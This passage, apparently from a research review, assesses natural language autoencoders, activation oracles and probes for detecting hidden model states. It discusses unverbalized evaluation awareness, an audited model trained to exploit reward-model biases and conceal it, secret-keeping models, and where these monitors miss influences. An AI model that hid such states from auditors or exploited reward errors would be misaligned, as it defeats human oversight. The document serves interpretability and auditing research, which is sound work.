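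Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond to all three changes in the same way. This seems right for the comparison with real use and for the rewritten prompts, because both change the format. Steering doesn't change the prompt, but a vector built from a sentence about testing could make the NLA mention tests even if the vector represents only the topic. The three checks show that the measure tracks something related to evaluation, but not that this is a belief about the model's own situation.

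Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the measure is not calibrated, so a figure of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. One reason is that the rule for flagging transcripts makes the figure depend on how many tokens are sampled. If each description independently had a 0.35% chance of being positive, sampling 50 tokens would flag 16% of transcripts, and sampling 100 would flag 30%. They recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

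#### Labels for individual prompts

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tried to label each prompt by whether the model believes it is being evaluated. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to mark that belief with a section sign (§) in its final answer and to leave evaluation out of its written reasoning. When they told the model in its instructions that the conversation was not an evaluation, the sign appeared in fewer than 1% of answers on every benchmark in that test.

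They then used activations from just before the reasoning began to predict whether the sign would appear. They tested probes, the Jacobian lens and an activation oracle, but not an NLA. These are the AUROCs for the best version of each method:

| Prompts | Probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real user conversations (WildChat) | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
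| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |

The table leaves out a fourth set of prompts, in which the first word almost reveals the answer. The scores in the table are still slightly optimistic, because the researchers compared 10 probes, 22 versions of the lens and 18 of the oracle and reported the best of each.

The labels may cause part of the difficulty. The sign appeared on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, but on only 5% of prompts from HarmBench, a safety test. It mostly tracks exam-like questions, so the results provide little evidence about whether these methods could detect a suspicion like the one in the blackmail scenario.

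Probes appear to perform better when the label is easier to predict. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes separated evaluation prompts from deployment prompts with AUROCs above 0.7 in every model tested. However, these probes may be responding to the format of the prompts.

### Asking the model instead

Asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test would take much less compute, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to prefer an NLA.

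First, a question lets the model go back over the conversation and combine clues that it hadn't combined while responding. Donnelly and colleagues cite figures from the UK AI Security Institute, in which Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations when asked after an interaction and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. The rate at which the models mentioned being evaluated without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Opus 4.6 may have recognised nearly half of the tests while responding and not said so, or it may have recognised them only when asked.

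It's less clear that an NLA avoids the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that a verbalizer is less able to draw new inferences because it receives one activation rather than the whole conversation. But one activation can carry a lot of information about the text so far, and the verbalizer is a full language model. Suppose a model represents a user's spelling and a mention of Cork but hasn't inferred that the user is Irish. A verbalizer that can read both clues from the activation might make that inference itself.

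In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age group, a book's period or an essay writer's native language. With almost all of the 32 phrasings, the model was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. They interpret this as knowledge that the model has but can't report. The verbalizer may also have learned to make these inferences during training, which began with summaries by a stronger model. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so an investigator with access to a stronger judge would not have needed the activations.

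The other reason is honesty, since a deceptive model may lie when questioned, whereas the verbalizer is rewarded for conveying the activation. This is an advantage, but the reward favours disclosing a fact only if the fact helps the reconstructor. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed*, Sood tested this on 200 cases in which a user stated an opinion before asking a question. Sood added a sentence to each description, stating either that the opinion had swayed the model or that it hadn't. The true sentence helped reconstruction no more than the false one. A verbalizer could therefore leave this fact out even if it had no tendency to conceal it.

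For Opus 4.6, the concern about new inferences seems more important than the concern about honesty, since the model was willing to identify 45.5% of the tests when asked. Honesty would matter more for a model with a reason to hide its awareness. Even then, an investigator could easily ask the question in a copy of the conversation and compare the answer with the NLA's descriptions.

### The hidden-objective audit

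The best evidence that a verbalizer can reveal what its target conceals comes from a new version of the hidden-objective audit. The target, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, learned of 52 supposed biases in reward models from documents describing an invented Oxford study. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of them, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate the target. To succeed, the agent had to establish that the target knew its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models.

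Without access to the target's training data, agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time, according to Anthropic. Agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders revealed features for particular habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

The NLA had an advantage over the sparse autoencoder because it began as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained traces of the Oxford study. The generic text that both learned from didn't mention the study. An auditor of a real model could use the same advantage. Starting as a copy also gave the verbalizer the target's concealment training, but it still mentioned reward models and sometimes named the study.

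The choice of layer helped more. The researchers trained the NLA on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model biases. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

Searching the training data was a strong baseline. Agents that could search only the pretraining data often found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and the NLA gave them no benefit. When agents could search all the training data, they concentrated on the later stages, and the NLA improved their results. The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found in the model.

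### Activation oracles

An investigator with a specific question can ask an activation oracle. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles to answer questions about hidden instructions, perform yes-or-no classification, and predict the text before or after an activation. One oracle can answer many questions, whereas probing requires a new probe for each concept.

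To find a secret word, the researchers take activations from the marker that opens the model's turn and ask the oracle "What is the secret word?" Oracles beat the published results of every other white-box method on all three kinds of secret-keeping model from Cywiński and colleagues. They also beat the published black-box results on two of the three, but black-box prompting did better on the third, where the secret is a hidden instruction. The oracles had trained only on the original models, before those models learned their secrets. The results may depend on how the secrets were trained into the models, as the white-box results did in Cywiński and colleagues' own tests.

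Like the verbalizers that Li and colleagues tested, an oracle may answer by recovering the input text, which *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls text inversion. Secret-word models provide one way to rule out text inversion. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), verbalizers trained on the original models read activations from models with three different secrets. The prompt was identical each time but the verbalizers gave three different answers, so the difference must have come from what each model had learned.

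Oracles are also sensitive to wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own and found that simple changes to a question shifted scores by about 10% in either direction. They compare, for example, "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?", which suggests an answer for the oracle to confirm. When asked about a model's response to a request about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a confident but made-up explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers trained these oracles on a single narrow set of questions, so others may be more reliable.

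An oracle still needs someone to name a topic in advance. Anyone who asks it "What is the secret word?" already assumes that there is one. With an NLA, someone still has to name the topic, but only when interpreting its descriptions. To count cases of evaluation awareness, for instance, the researchers had to define the concept for their grader.

### Can sentences reach a state that has no words?

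Sentences can describe many concepts that have no name, as long as some combination of ordinary words expresses them. But NLAs can miss even states that are easy to describe.

Denamganaï put hints, such as a professor's opinion, before multiple-choice questions, and also ran the questions without hints to see whether the hint had changed the answer. On MMLU questions, a probe on the activations detected whether the hint had changed the answer with an AUROC of 0.73 for a Qwen model and 0.87 for a Gemma model. None of the 465 NLA descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned the hint. Information about the correct answers can help with this task, because the hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong one. On questions that the Qwen model got wrong without a hint, where this shortcut fails, the probe still scored 0.84, though with a wide margin of error.

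Sood found a similar gap with survey questions, which have no correct answer. The NLA descriptions revealed which option the model chose, with an AUROC of at least 0.98, but were much worse at revealing whether outside influence had changed its choice:

| Influence | NLA description | The model's answer alone | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A persona with a stated preference | 0.601 | 0.616 | 0.683 |
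| A claim that most people chose an option | 0.577 | 0.579 | 0.859 |

On the claim about what most people chose, the activations held much more information than the descriptions did. The probe was trained on this exact question, so the comparison doesn't show that probes are better monitors in general. It does show that when a description doesn't mention a state, that is poor evidence that the model lacks it.

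Longer training may not help. Bazzani and Mossing found that early in training, their NLA's descriptions became better at revealing a book's historical period, but they later became worse even as reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that the verbalizer drops information that is less useful for reconstruction. Training with a different objective might preserve that information.

A state that no combination of ordinary words describes would be harder still. The verbalizer is first trained on summaries by a language model that sees only the text, so they cover only what a reader of the text could put into words. AXBENCH's generated examples have the same limitation. Reinforcement learning can train the verbalizer to describe things these summaries leave out, as the references to the Oxford study show, but the penalty on unusual writing discourages new language. If the verbalizer did produce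 a phrase that helped the reconstructor recover a state people have no words for, the phrase might look like nonsense to a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are also uncertain whether an NLA would detect a hidden trigger that the model can't put into words.

Researchers could look for such states in what the reconstruction leaves out, h − R(z). If they have examples of a concept but no name for it, as with the chess concepts from AlphaZero, they could train one probe on the original activations and another on these remainders. If both probes detect the concept equally well, the descriptions probably failed to convey it. But the reconstructor might have failed to use information in the descriptions, so researchers would also need to check whether a reader could sort the same examples using the descriptions alone.
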